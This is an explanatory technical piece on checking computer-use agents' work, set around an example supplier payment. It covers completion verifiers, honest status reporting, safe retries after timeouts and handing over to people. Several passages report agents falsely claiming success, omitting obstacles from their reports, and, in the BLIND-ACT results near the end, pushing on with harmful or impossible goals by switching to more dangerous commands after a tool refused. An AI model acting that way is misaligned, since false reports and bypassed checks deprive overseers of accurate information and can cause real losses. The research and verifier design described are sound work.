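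Under the system's instructions, the agent should open and read a saved file, reload a changed web page, and take a screenshot to check appearance. To check an exact value in an application, it should read the value back from the application. Reading the value back is reasonable for most office work but too weak for a supplier's account number, because the number the agent reads may still be unsaved.

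The instructions also include a good reason to make changes through the program itself. A program with an open document works on its own copy, and saving that copy overwrites any edits made to the file by another route. Reading the file doesn't carry this risk, but the agent has to remember that unsaved changes aren't in the file yet.

*StateAct* works mostly through code and uses the screen only where it has to. Its checker reads the saved result when the main agent reports that it has finished. The checker receives the original task but not the agent's account of its work, and it can't edit files. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) uses the screen to check changes made by code, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. After code changes a file, the agent at the screen receives a summary of what it should see, such as the number of records and their time range.

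| System and model | Use of the additional route | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFO², GPT-4o | Commands for office actions | Tasks completed | 16.3% | 22.4% |
| UFO², o1 | Commands for office actions | Tasks completed | 16.3% | 24.5% |
| Hybrid Computer Use, GPT-5.4 | Acting and reading through the accessibility tree | Average score | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| StateAct, Claude Opus 4.8 | Checking the saved result | Tasks fully completed | 23.1% | 26.9% |

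Only the last row isolates the effect of checking, and its gain is four tasks out of 108, which could be chance. The UFO² gains are also only three or four tasks out of 49. All the differences are in the same direction, so mixing routes probably helps, but these experiments don't show how much a second channel reduces undetected failures.

*StateAct*'s checker also shows the limits of a second channel. It rejected eight of the 76 flawed results that reached it. It could detect missing or misplaced files, but most of the flawed results contained wrong values or followed a misreading of the task. The checker worked from the same sources as the agent and often interpreted them the same way. Similarly, if the agent misreads the new account number as 7024, a database query will only confirm that the database contains 7024. To catch the error, a person or another model has to read the number in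 the supplier's letter without seeing the agent's version.

Checks of stored data can also miss failures visible only in what the program displays, according to findings from the safety benchmark OS-Harm cited in *StatePortal* (2026). Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks out of their benchmark because code couldn't fully check them. For instance, a diagram's file may contain an arrow without making clear whether it visibly connects the right two boxes. For such tasks, the screenshot is better evidence than the file, which becomes the second channel.

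### If the data are readable, why use the screen?

A company that can query its accounting database doesn't need an agent that clicks through forms if the system also offers a supported way to make changes. Software can then change the account number without using the screen. *StateAct* needed the screen in only 28 of 108 tasks, mostly because it could edit files and application data directly.

But many companies can read a system's data without being able to write to it safely. A database administrator may limit reporting software to a read-only login. A script can check the supplier's account number by finding one value, but to change it, the script would have to do everything that the Save button does, which may include validating the number, asking a second employee for approval, updating other tables and adding an entry to the audit log. In an old program with undocumented logic, perhaps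 nobody can list all these steps. Writing 7042 straight into the supplier table could bypass the approval and still leave 3318 in the table that the payment program uses.

Commands also often cover too little, as they did in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues. A command-line-only version of *StateAct* averaged a partial score of 45.9 percent on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 54.8 percent for the same model working from screenshots. That version also lacked the checker and the helper agents, so the missing screen explains only part of the gap.

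Giving an agent a login that can read every supplier's bank details is a security risk, especially if the agent also reads emails and web pages. The company can instead keep the login in a separate script that accepts a supplier number and returns only the account number and the time it was last changed. The agent can then run the check without seeing other data or changing anything.

### When no second channel exists

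When the agent can check a change only through the program's screens, it should use the most independent view the program offers, usually by logging in again and looking up the supplier from a different screen. This can reveal that the agent was seeing a copy held in the old session, but not that the overnight batch will reject the change.

The company may be able to create a second channel. Many old programs can print a list of changed supplier records, and a script could read a scheduled export of that list each morning. If this is impossible, an employee can phone the supplier after a small first payment and ask whether it arrived. Doing this for every invoice would be excessive, but a call costs little compared with sending a large sum to the wrong account.

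Until some such evidence arrives, the agent should treat the new account number as unconfirmed and leave the 4,200-dollar invoice unpaid.

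## Deciding that the whole task is done and reporting it

An agent can confirm every change it makes and still leave the task unfinished. Suppose it has to update the supplier's account number and pay the invoice. It changes the number to 7042, reads it back from the database and stops. Its checks have all passed, but the invoice is unpaid. Each check tests a step the agent took, so no check fails when the agent forgets a step.

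Checks on single steps miss other mistakes too. If the company has two entries for the supplier, the agent may change and verify the one that the invoice doesn't use. It may fill in the payment correctly but leave it as an unsubmitted draft. A completion verifier therefore has to start from the user's instruction and work out what should now be true, whatever steps the agent took.

In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected examples of such mistakes by having people record pairs of similar tasks and then swapping the instructions. In one case, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then coloring and exporting it without trouble. In another, someone posts a project update to a channel for all staff, which the instruction didn't ask for. When the researchers withheld the instructions, the open model Qwen 3.6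 27B judged 98.9 percent of the recordings successful, whether or not they matched their instructions.

### What the verifier gets to see

The simplest verifiers look only at the last screenshot. Others use the screenshots and actions from the whole run. The most thorough ones inspect the application after the agent has stopped, by opening records, reading files or querying a database.

| Mistake in the supplier task | Last screenshot | Recorded run | Fresh checks in the application |
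|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never opened the invoice | Visible only if the last screen lists open invoices | Visible, because no step opens it | Visible, because the invoice is still open |
| The agent changed the wrong entry for the supplier | Visible if the screen shows the entry's number | Visible if a screenshot shows both entries | Visible if the verifier looks up which entry the invoice uses |
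| The agent left the payment as a draft | Visible if the screen shows the payment's status | Visible, because no step submits it | Visible in the list of payments |
| The database rejected the new number without an error | Invisible | Invisible | Visible in the stored record |

In 2024, Wornow and colleagues gave GPT-4 recordings of 30 web workflows and asked whether each workflow was complete. One in ten of its "complete" verdicts was wrong (precision 0.90), and it failed to recognize 16 percent of the finished workflows (recall 0.84). The researchers made the unfinished examples by cutting off recordings of successful work at a random point. None of these examples showed an agent finishing the wrong task, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

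Sumyk and Kosovan (2025), in *Are We Done Yet?*, used only the last screenshot to judge completion, but they tested real agents. They wrote 1,260 tasks, 30 for each of 42 built-in macOS applications, ranging from opening the calendar to filtering the App Store for free apps. Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, OpenAI's Operator and the open-source UI-TARS attempted the tasks. Five AI models then judged whether each task was done, and people supplied the correct answers.

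The judges were right 52 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the judge and the agent. A coin toss would be right about 50 percent of the time, yet Sumyk and Kosovan call the judges' accuracy consistently high. They also don't report false confirmations and false alarms separately.

When a judge decided that a task wasn't done, the agent received its reasons and got one more attempt, continuing from the current screen. This raised success rates by an average of 27 percent, so that an agent that had completed 40 percent of tasks, for example, would reach about 51 percent. The researchers didn't test a retry without the judge's reasons, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt alone.

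Feedback can't help after a check wrongly confirms that the task is done, because the run ends there. When a check wrongly reports that a finished task is incomplete, the agent goes back to work on it, which is harmless if the task was to turn on dark mode but not if it was to make a payment.

### How VLAA-GUI decides when to stop

*Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLAA-GUI, an agent that can't finish a task without passing a completion check. The agent first turns the instruction into one to three success criteria that it can observe on the screen. For the supplier task, these might be that the supplier's record shows 7042 and that the invoice's status is "Paid". At every step, the agent compares each criterion with the visible evidence. If a criterion contains an exact value, the agent must cite that value from the screen or a command's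 output.

Once all the criteria hold and the screen is stable, the agent claims to be done. A separate model call then checks the claim. This judge receives the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent steps, so it can notice a requirement that the agent left out of its criteria. The judge is instructed to require direct evidence for everything, to look for visible confirmation of actions such as saving or sending, and to risk rejecting a finished task rather than accept an unfinished one. If it accepts the claim but lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure", the software changes the verdict to incomplete. After a rejection, the agent receives the reasons and continues.

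In one task, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide, a template that controls the look of other slides, and claimed to be done. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still gray and the file was unsaved. The agent looked up instructions online, found a second master slide and changed that too. The judge rejected the second claim because the file was still unsaved, and accepted the third after the agent pressed Ctrl+S.

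An agent that can't finish may repeat itself until its steps run out, so VLAA-GUI also has a loop breaker. If the same action on the same target changes nothing twice, the agent must switch to another kind of input, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a menu. If the same screen appears three times without progress, the agent must change its whole approach. A model also reviews the recent steps after every action and can require a change if it detects a less obvious loop.

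VLAA-GUI completed 77.5 percent of 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks using Claude Opus 4.6, with up to 100 steps per task. Newer agents have passed 85 percent. VLAA-GUI also completed 61.0 percent of the 154 tasks in WindowsAgentArena using the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Han and colleagues also tested the agent with one part removed at a time.

| Version, with up to 100 steps | OSWorld-Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld-Verified, Gemini 3 Flash | WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash |
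|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 71.7% | 68.8% | 61.0% |
| Without the completion checks | 68.8% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Without the loop breaker | 71.6% | 67.0% | 55.8% |
| Without online search | 70.0% | 65.8% | 53.9% |

The completion checks helped in all three columns, but they use up steps. When Gemini 3 Flash had only 15 steps per OSWorld task, it scored 11.3 percentage points lower with the checks than without them. The loop breaker made almost no difference to Sonnet 4.6, which rarely got stuck.

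The checks prevented few false claims of success. With them, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly reported success on 91 OSWorld tasks, down from 105 without them, and Gemini 3 Flash on 100, down from 102. Even with the checks, more than a quarter of each model's claims of success were wrong according to the benchmark. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because OSWorld-Verified's scripts sometimes reject good work. In an audit of another agent's runs, two reviewers working with Cui and colleagues agreed that 34 runs the scripts had marked as failures were successful.

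Much of the remaining problem may come from requiring success to be visible on screen. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a screen can look right when the file contents are wrong or the program hasn't yet saved a change.

### Accuracy can hide false confirmations

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared three verifiers that judge a whole web task from its recording: the older WebVoyager and WebJudge, and their own Universal Verifier. They also ran the older two with a newer model, GPT-5.2. The comparison used 140 human-labeled runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent.

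| Verifier and model | Accuracy | Failed runs wrongly confirmed | Successful runs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 67% | 45% | 24% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 70% | 10% | 44% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 72% | 22% | 33% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 64% | 7% | 57% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1% | 32% |

WebVoyager's accuracy barely changed with the newer model, but false confirmations fell from 45 to 10 percent and false alarms nearly doubled. A company paying suppliers would much prefer the newer version, but would have little reason to if it looked only at accuracy.

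The Universal Verifier writes its list of requirements from the task alone, because a model that has seen the run tends to write requirements that fit what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each requirement and examines the most relevant ones, so it can find evidence that appeared only briefly in the middle of a long run. It searches separately for side effects nobody requested, such as a warranty added to an order.

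The 1 percent is probably too low, because the researchers measured it on the same 140 runs they used to develop the verifier. On 106 other runs, labeled by outside reviewers, the verifier marked 8 percent of the failures as successes. The reviewers also made mistakes. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6 percent of their judgments, nearly always from success to failure.

Near misses are harder to detect. Lù and colleagues tested judges on 528 recorded runs that three other models had often misjudged. When they received the whole run at once, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost equal balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on valid and on invalid runs), at 77.6 and 77.4 percent. But Qwen wrongly confirmed 38.5 percent of the invalid runs, and Gemini 15.3 percent. The best judge, GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording, wrongly confirmed 10 percent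 of the invalid runs and wrongly rejected 28 percent of the valid ones.

Judges had the most trouble identifying runs that achieved the goal but also caused harm or did something unwanted. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the run with the message to all staff. These recordings show people carrying out a similar task correctly, so the results don't measure how well the judges would recognize an agent that crashed or gave up.

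### Inspecting the application after the run

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that gathers its own evidence on the computer where the agent worked. It first finds which applications are present and where they keep their data. It then turns the instruction into requirements and checks them by running read-only commands and database queries and by looking at the screen again. It marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown.

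VeriCUA counts a requirement as met only if lasting data, such as a file or database record, confirms it at least once, and as unmet only if two separate checks contradict it. It can use the agent's own statement that it finished the task to decide where to look, but never as confirmation by itself. If some requirements remain unknown and none is unmet, VeriCUA gives no verdict on the task.

The researchers compared it with a judge that sees only the instruction and the last screenshot. Both used Gemini 3 Flash. ScienceBoard, one of the three benchmarks, consists of tasks in scientific software.

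| Benchmark | Screenshot judge: accuracy | Screenshot judge: false confirmations | VeriCUA: accuracy | VeriCUA: false confirmations | VeriCUA: no verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 78.4% | 15.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% | 18% |
| OSWorld | 73.4% | 27.9% | 79.5% | 13.9% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard | 71.6% | 24.8% | 86.4% | 5.4% | 30% |

In the accuracy figures, "no verdict" counts as "failed". On ScienceBoard, the agent completed 23.7 percent of the tasks, so a program that always answered "failed" would have been right 76.3 percent of the time, more often than the screenshot judge. More than half of the ScienceBoard tasks that the judge confirmed as complete had actually failed.

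The VeriCUA paper attributes about 18 of the system's 28 false confirmations on OSWorld to errors in the benchmark's own scripts, so its true false-confirmation rate there is probably lower than reported. The AndroidWorld figure comes from only three wrongly confirmed runs, so the true rate could easily be twice as high.

In one AndroidWorld task, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The screenshot judge and a checking script that a model had written for the task both accepted the result. VeriCUA counted the new files on the phone and rejected it.

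*Fara-1.5* (2026) describes a broader way to find unwanted changes that an agent makes on test websites. Software compares every row of the database before and after the run, and a model judges whether the differences match the intended change "and nothing else". In the supplier task, the comparison should show one new account number, one payment, and whatever entries the program adds automatically. It would also show changes to fields that nobody had thought to check. But colleagues may also be changing a company's live database during the run, so the software would have to separate their changes from the agent's.

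### Same model, same screenshot, same mistake

A verifier adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, which can happen when the two use the same model, the same screenshots, or both. In VLAA-GUI they share both, which may help explain why so many false claims got through. Sharing sources with the agent also limited *StateAct*'s checker.

VeriCUA's results suggest that using the same model for the agent and the verifier is a smaller problem if the verifier gathers its own evidence. Gemini 3 Flash powered both the agents and the verifier, yet the verifier rejected about 80 percent of the agents' false reports of completion. Sun and colleagues also found that adding a screen check to several checks of stored data improved the verdicts more than repeating the data checks did.

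Access to stored data didn't always reduce false confirmations. On AndroidWorld, a version of VeriCUA that could inspect only the interface wrongly confirmed three of 41 failed runs, as many as the full version. But the interface-only version reached a verdict on only 45 percent of the runs, compared with 82 percent for the full version. The strict rules seem to have kept false confirmations low in both versions, while the stored data allowed verdicts in cases where the screen didn't show enough.

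There is less evidence about using a different model. In the macOS study, GPT-4o correctly judged 61 percent of runs by OpenAI's agent, compared with 69 percent for Anthropic's agent and 64 percent for UI-TARS. Those results fit the idea that related models share mistakes, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's don't, because it did slightly better on Anthropic's agent (71 percent) than on OpenAI's (69 percent). A proper test would give two verifiers identical evidence on the same runs, with only one of them using the agent's model.

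For a company, the best-supported choice is to give the verifier fresh evidence and the original documents, but not the agent's account of its work. Using a different model for the verifier than for the agent may also help.

### What agents leave out of their reports

The user often sees only the agent's final message. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that in two tests the new models were less likely than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that uses the same models in its own software may therefore need to write similar instructions itself.

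Models from other companies have a related problem. Without VLAA-GUI's completion checks, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 claimed success on 95.5 percent of the OSWorld tasks it failed, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so on 91.9 percent. These figures come from Han and colleagues, not from the companies. The measure is also different, because it counts a false claim of success whether or not the agent knew it had failed. The agent may have misjudged the result and believed it saved a file, or it may have found the file missing and withheld that. The user can't tell which happened from a message that only reports the task as done.

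Software can catch some omissions by comparing the report with the log of the run. VLAA-GUI's judge must reject a claim of success if the log shows errors or failed commands, even if the screenshot looks right. A similar rule for reports would require the agent to list every error and missing file in the log and explain what it did about each. The rule would miss obstacles that appeared only as a message on the screen, unless a model also read the screenshots.

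### A report with three kinds of result

A useful report lists what the user asked for, one result at a time, and gives each a status:

- **Confirmed** means that a check found the intended effect, and the report names the check.
- **Attempted** means that the agent carried out the action, but the check of its effect is still to come.
- **Unknown** means that the available evidence can't show whether the effect occurred.

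In the supplier example, suppose the agent has changed the account number, confirmed the change in the database and clicked Pay. The program sends payments to the bank at six o'clock. At 10:50 a.m., the agent's report might look like this.

| Result the user wants | Status | Evidence | Still to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The database lists account 7042 for the supplier | Confirmed | The record showed 3318 before the change; a database query at 10:44 returned 7042 | Nothing |
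| The program has sent one payment of $4,200 to account 7042 | Attempted | The agent clicked Pay once at 10:47, and the program showed "Payment created" | Check the list of sent payments after 18:00; don't pay again before then |
| The supplier has received the money | Unknown | The accounting program has no information from the supplier's bank | Ask the supplier to confirm receipt |

Below the table, the agent lists obstacles: "The supplier's letter was not in the folder. I took the number 7042 from your instruction and could not compare it with the letter." Without this note, the user might take "Confirmed" to mean that the agent had compared the number with the letter. The agent would also list here anything it found had definitely failed.

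The agent should be able to write "Confirmed" only next to a check that appears in the log. VeriCUA's software rejects any finding that cites a check the verifier never ran, and a company can apply the same rule to reports. The company's software would fill in the time and the returned value itself. It could also write the first line of the report, which here would be "Not finished: 1 of 3 results confirmed".

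The report also has to name the person or program that will check the payment list after 18:00, because the agent's run ended in the morning.

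## When the result is unknown: retry, undo or stop

Suppose the agent clicks Submit in the accounting program to confirm a $4,200 payment to the supplier, and the screen freezes. The click may never have reached the server. The server may have recorded the payment and sent a reply that got lost. The request may also be waiting in a queue and go through ten minutes later. The screen looks the same in each case, but clicking Submit again is right only if the original request never arrived and never will.

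A timeout is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. If the network loses a share $p$ of requests and a share $q$ of replies, the share of timeouts in which the server has recorded the payment anyway is

$$\frac{q(1-p)}{p+q(1-p)}$$

When a payment times out, the network may have lost either the request or the reply. If it loses 1 percent of each, about half of the timed-out payments went through. If it loses 3 percent of replies and 1 percent of requests, about 75 percent went through, and an agent that clicked again after every timeout would pay most of these invoices twice.

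### Two timeouts at the Post Office

Staff in British post offices had this problem with Horizon, their accounting system. Jenkins (2015), in *Duplicate Remittances*, describes how a postmistress transferred 8,000 pounds in cash from a main branch to the outreach service at Dalmellington, which brings post office equipment to small villages. Horizon recorded the cash's arrival four times, so the outreach branch's accounts listed 32,000 pounds when it had 8,000, and the system showed a deficit of 24,000.

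A document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry attributes the error to two faults combined. A forced log-out left a login script unfinished, and the script that recorded the delivery didn't end properly. The delivery script's last screen prompted the user to press Enter to complete the transfer. Computer Weekly reports that screen freezes had forced the user to log off, so the transfer seemed to have failed and the user tried again.

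In another case, by contrast, the retry was necessary. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Drop and Go Bug* (2025) describes a £100 phone top-up that timed out, after which the branch tried again. The branch accounts recorded the first attempt as successful despite the timeout. Womble Bond Dickinson's *Drop and Go Bug* (2025), a law firm's summary of the same case, adds that a separate system run by Accenture had received only one top-up, which matched the second attempt. If staff had checked the branch accounts after the timeout, they would have found a top-up that Accenture's system never received.

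### Why more messages don't settle it

The Two Generals problem shows why the accounting program and the server can't rule out this uncertainty by confirming each other's messages. In the version in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), two divisions of an army are camped on hills above a valley where the enemy is waiting. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

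General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so A won't attack yet. B sends back an acknowledgment, which also arrives. B doesn't know that it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B won't attack yet either. A would now have to acknowledge the acknowledgment, and so on. The generals can't agree to attack even though every message arrives.

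Halpern and Moses prove that no cleverer exchange would help. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack after $n$ delivered messages. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. Because the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must also attack either way. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and $n-1$ would be enough. Repeating the argument removes every message, so the generals would have to coordinate without communicating, which is impossible.

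If the accounting program and the server may each act only when certain that the other will act too, no finite number of messages over an unreliable connection can give them that certainty. But if the server's reply arrives, the agent can still learn that the server recorded the payment, even though the server won't know whether the agent received the reply. If no reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the server recorded the payment. A more reliable network makes this rarer, but a better model doesn't help, because the missing reply is the evidence the agent would need.

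### What can still be guaranteed

Paying an invoice is easier than coordinating a joint attack because the two sides don't have to act at the same moment, so a weaker guarantee is enough.

| Rule | Payments that can result | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| At most once: send the request once and never repeat it | None or one | Someone who looks for missing payments |
| At least once: repeat the request until a reply arrives | One or more | A connection that eventually works |
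| At least once, with duplicates removed | One | A key that identifies the payment, and a server that remembers which keys it has processed |

The last rule is what software vendors usually mean by "exactly once". The agent may still wait a long time to learn the result, but repeating the request in the meantime does no harm.

In *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say that the outside service has to ensure that it processes a repeated request only once. They call the alternatives "a mess" and note that most platforms assume the service does this. An agent can't safely assume the same of an old, undocumented accounting program. Unless someone has tested how the program handles duplicates, the agent should click Submit at most once and then find out what happened.

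### Wait, look up, and only then retry

Stonebraker and colleagues also describe what to do when a service doesn't remove duplicates. The software reads the relevant values before it sends the request. If no reply comes, it reads them again. If the values have changed as requested, the request worked. If they haven't changed, the software sends the request again. If they have changed in some other way, the software can't tell what happened, and a person may have to find out.

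This works well for an agent that has recorded its starting values, but finding the old values isn't enough to justify a retry. arc42's *Saga Pattern* warns of a "timeout race", in which a step that timed out succeeds late. Stonebraker and colleagues have the software lock the values in the service when it first reads them, but an agent working through a screen often can't do that.

Suppose the agent logs in again at 10:52 and finds no payment for the invoice. It submits the payment again, and the program reports success at 10:53. At 10:58 the server works through its backlog and records the original request too. The supplier gets two payments totaling 8,400 dollars, although the lookup at 10:52 was correct.

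The agent therefore needs to go through these steps in order:

1. Wait at least as long as the program's slowest normal response, without clicking in the frozen window.
2. Look up the payment through a second channel, or at least from a new session.
3. If the payment is there, record it and don't pay again.
4. If it is absent, find out whether the original request can still arrive.
5. Retry only if it can't. Otherwise, stop and hand the case to a person.

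The fourth step is the hardest. Good evidence that the payment will not go through would be an entry in the program's list of rejected payments, or confirmation that someone has canceled the waiting request. An empty queue after the program has closed the day's payment run may also be enough, if the company knows that every request passes through that queue. An hour without a sign of the payment is weaker evidence, since some programs hold requests until the evening. Closing the frozen window is not evidence that a request already sent from it will fail.

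### Setting an address and adding a payment

The procedure can be less strict for idempotent actions, such as setting a supplier's address, than for adding a payment, but the agent should still read the record before retrying. If a colleague has corrected the address since the first attempt, the retry would restore the error. Some programs also email the supplier after each save, so a retry can send a second email even if the address stays the same.

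A unique key can make a payment safe to repeat. For example, the program might refuse to pay the same supplier's invoice 1041 twice. If the original request went through, the program rejects the retry, and the agent learns from the rejection that a payment already exists. If the original arrives after the retry, the program rejects the original instead. The server has to check the number and record the payment in a single operation, or two requests that arrive together could both pass the check.

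The key has to stay the same on every attempt, because many programs would treat "1041", "01041" and "INV-1041" as three different invoices. An agent defeats the protection against duplicates if it tries to get past a warning by adding a letter to the invoice number or clicking "Continue anyway". The key should also include the supplier's number, since two suppliers may both send an invoice 1041. If the company pays an invoice in installments, the key needs the installment number too.

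Some programs accept duplicates but let users search payments by invoice number. The agent can search for the number after a timeout, but this doesn't protect against the original request arriving after the search. If the payment form has only a free-text reference field, the agent can enter a unique reference before it clicks Submit and search for that.

The cash delivery to Dalmellington had a suitable key in its barcode. According to Computer Weekly, the user had scanned the barcode only once. Horizon could have prevented the three extra entries by refusing to accept the same barcode twice.

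### What false alarms do to retries

An agent may repeat an action not only because the screen froze, but also because its check wrongly reports a failure. When GPT-4 was tested at judging single actions in 2024, its precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.85 meant a false alarm rate of 15 percent and a false confirmation rate of about 1.5 percent.

In real work, most actions succeed. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments and 950 succeed. At these rates, the check misses about one of the 50 failures but flags about 142 successful payments as failed. If the agent retries whenever the check reports a failure, it attempts about 142 duplicate payments. The duplicates would total roughly $600,000 at $4,200 each, unless the program rejected them.

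The 1.5 percent applies only to failures that leave the screen unchanged. The right-hand column below is based on a guess that the check wrongly confirms 30 percent of failures that do change the screen. A judge that saw only the last screenshot wrongly confirmed a similar share of failed OSWorld tasks (27.9 percent).

| In 1,000 payments, of which 950 work | 1.5% of failures wrongly confirmed | 30% of failures wrongly confirmed |
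|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | About 1 | 15 |
| Failures caught | About 49 | 35 |
| Successful payments flagged as failed | About 142 | About 142 |
| Share of all flags that are false alarms | 74% | 80% |
| Share of confirmed payments that really worked | 99.9% | 98.2% |

Precision alone can mislead. In the last row, even the much worse check has a precision of 98.2 percent because most payments work.

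Repeated retries make the duplicates worse. If the agent keeps paying until the check confirms a payment, and each check is independent, the expected number of duplicates is

$$950\times(0.15+0.15^2+0.15^3+\dots)=950\times\frac{0.15}{0.85}\approx 168$$

In practice the checks wouldn't be independent. A model that overlooks the small line reporting a successful payment may well overlook that line again on the next check and keep paying.

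A lookup before each retry removes most of this risk. If the lookup misses only 1 percent of completed payments, one or two duplicates remain instead of 142. But it doesn't catch the 15 missed failures, because the agent never looks up a payment that the screen check has confirmed. To catch those, the company has to look up confirmed payments too, or reconcile the whole batch afterward.

Models newer than GPT-4 probably raise fewer false alarms, but even a 2 percent rate would lead to 19 attempted duplicates in 1,000 payments. So a company shouldn't let the screen check alone trigger a second payment.

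### Undoing an action with another action

If the agent has paid twice, someone has to correct the error. A database can undo a transaction that fails partway before anyone else sees its changes. Gray (1981) explains in *The Transaction Concept* that once a transaction is complete, only another transaction can change its effects, and calls this second one a compensating transaction. Accountants have long worked this way, correcting a wrong entry by adding a new one instead of erasing it.

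*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied the idea to long transactions, which hold on to parts of a database and delay other users. It proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of shorter ones, called a saga, and letting other users' transactions run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions amend the part that was done.

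Restoring the old value isn't always the right compensation, because someone may have changed the record in the meantime. Stonebraker and colleagues mention a 10 percent raise followed by a separate raise of five dollars. If the salary starts at 1,000 dollars, the raises bring it to 1,100 and then 1,105. Setting it back to 1,000 would cancel both raises, and dividing by 1.1 would leave about 1,004.55. Undoing only the first raise should leave 1,005, so the compensation has to subtract 100 dollars.

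In the supplier task, each compensating action leaves something behind.

| Action | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Change the account number to 7042 | Set it back to 3318 | Any payment made in between has gone to 7042 |
| Pay 4,200 dollars | Ask the supplier to return the money | Two entries in the books, perhaps a bank fee, and no money until the supplier agrees |
| Email the supplier that the payment is on its way | Send a correction | The supplier may already have acted on the first email |

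Nobody can reliably recall the email, and the company can't force an immediate return of the money through its accounting program. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for software developers, advises identifying irreversible steps and allowing them only after all critical checks have succeeded. Stonebraker and colleagues put an irreversible step last, and split a process with several such steps into separate processes that each end with one. Here, the agent would check the account number and any approvals before it pays. The email to the supplier would be a separate task that starts only after someone or something has confirmed the payment.

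Compensation is also a poor response when the screen freezes, because the agent needs to know whether the original action took effect. If it reverses a payment that the server hasn't yet processed, the payment may still go through afterward, as in arc42's example of a charge that lands after its refund. The compensating action can also time out, leaving the agent with two unknown results. Microsoft recommends making compensating steps idempotent for this reason and recording their progress.

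### Handing over to a person

Microsoft advises pausing for human review when a case is ambiguous or has a high impact, and a payment with an unknown result is both. Wornow and colleagues, who tested GPT-4's checks, suggest a list of sensitive actions that automatically transfer control to a person. For payments, it would be more practical to transfer control only when the lookup hasn't shown whether the payment went through. In the example with 1,000 payments, the screen check flags about 192, which is too many to hand over. If the lookup resolves 95 percent of them, about ten remain for a person to review.

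The person who takes over sees the same frozen screen as the agent and may make the same mistake. The handover should therefore contain the evidence and a clear warning, for example:

> I don't know whether the $4,200 payment for invoice 1041 to account 7042 went through. I clicked Submit once, at 10:47, and the screen froze (screenshot attached). I checked from a new session at 10:52 and 11:10 and found no payment for this invoice. The request may still be in the queue for the 18:00 bank run, so I recommend checking the list of sent payments after that before paying again. The invoice is due on Friday.

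The number of clicks limits how many payments could appear. The lookup times show how old the evidence is, and the due date shows how long the person can wait. Microsoft recommends that an alert include the reason for the failure and an identifier that links it to the original operation. Here the invoice number can be that identifier.

The company's software should also put the invoice on hold so that another employee or a new run of the agent doesn't pay it in the meantime. For the same reason, it should record "about to submit payment for invoice 1041" before the click. Stonebraker and colleagues describe systems that save each completed step so that a restarted process can continue from the last one. But if the process crashes right after clicking Submit, that step hasn't been saved yet, and the restarted agent needs the earlier note to know that it should look for the payment before submitting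 again.

### Whether agents stop when they should

These rules help only if the agent follows them. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents pursue a goal even when they should stop or question it, a tendency they call blind goal-directedness. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks, 30 for each of three situations, on the same kind of virtual Linux computer as OSWorld. Nine models attempted the tasks, with at most 15 steps per task.

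An AI judge, o4-mini, used the agent's reasoning, its actions and the accessibility tree to decide whether the agent intended to pursue the goal blindly and whether it fully carried out the undesired action.

| Situation | Example | Blind intention | Undesired action completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm appears only in context | Post the contents of a file that turns out to contain a threat | 81.1% | 52.5% |
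| The instruction is ambiguous | Run "a script" that tidies a folder containing two scripts, one of which deletes all the files | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| The goal is contradictory or impossible | Create a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition on a far smaller disk | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The impossible tasks are the most similar to the frozen payment screen. When the partition tool rejected the request, some agents switched to the command line and tried again with more dangerous commands. This sometimes damaged the virtual machine so badly that it no longer started. An agent that behaved this way might respond to a frozen payment form by looking for another way to pay.

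Claude Opus 4 showed blind intentions in 63.3 percent of the tasks and DeepSeek-R1 in 95.5 percent. Two small models completed only about a fifth of the undesired actions, but Shayegani and colleagues attribute this to lack of ability, since the small models showed blind intentions as often as larger ones.

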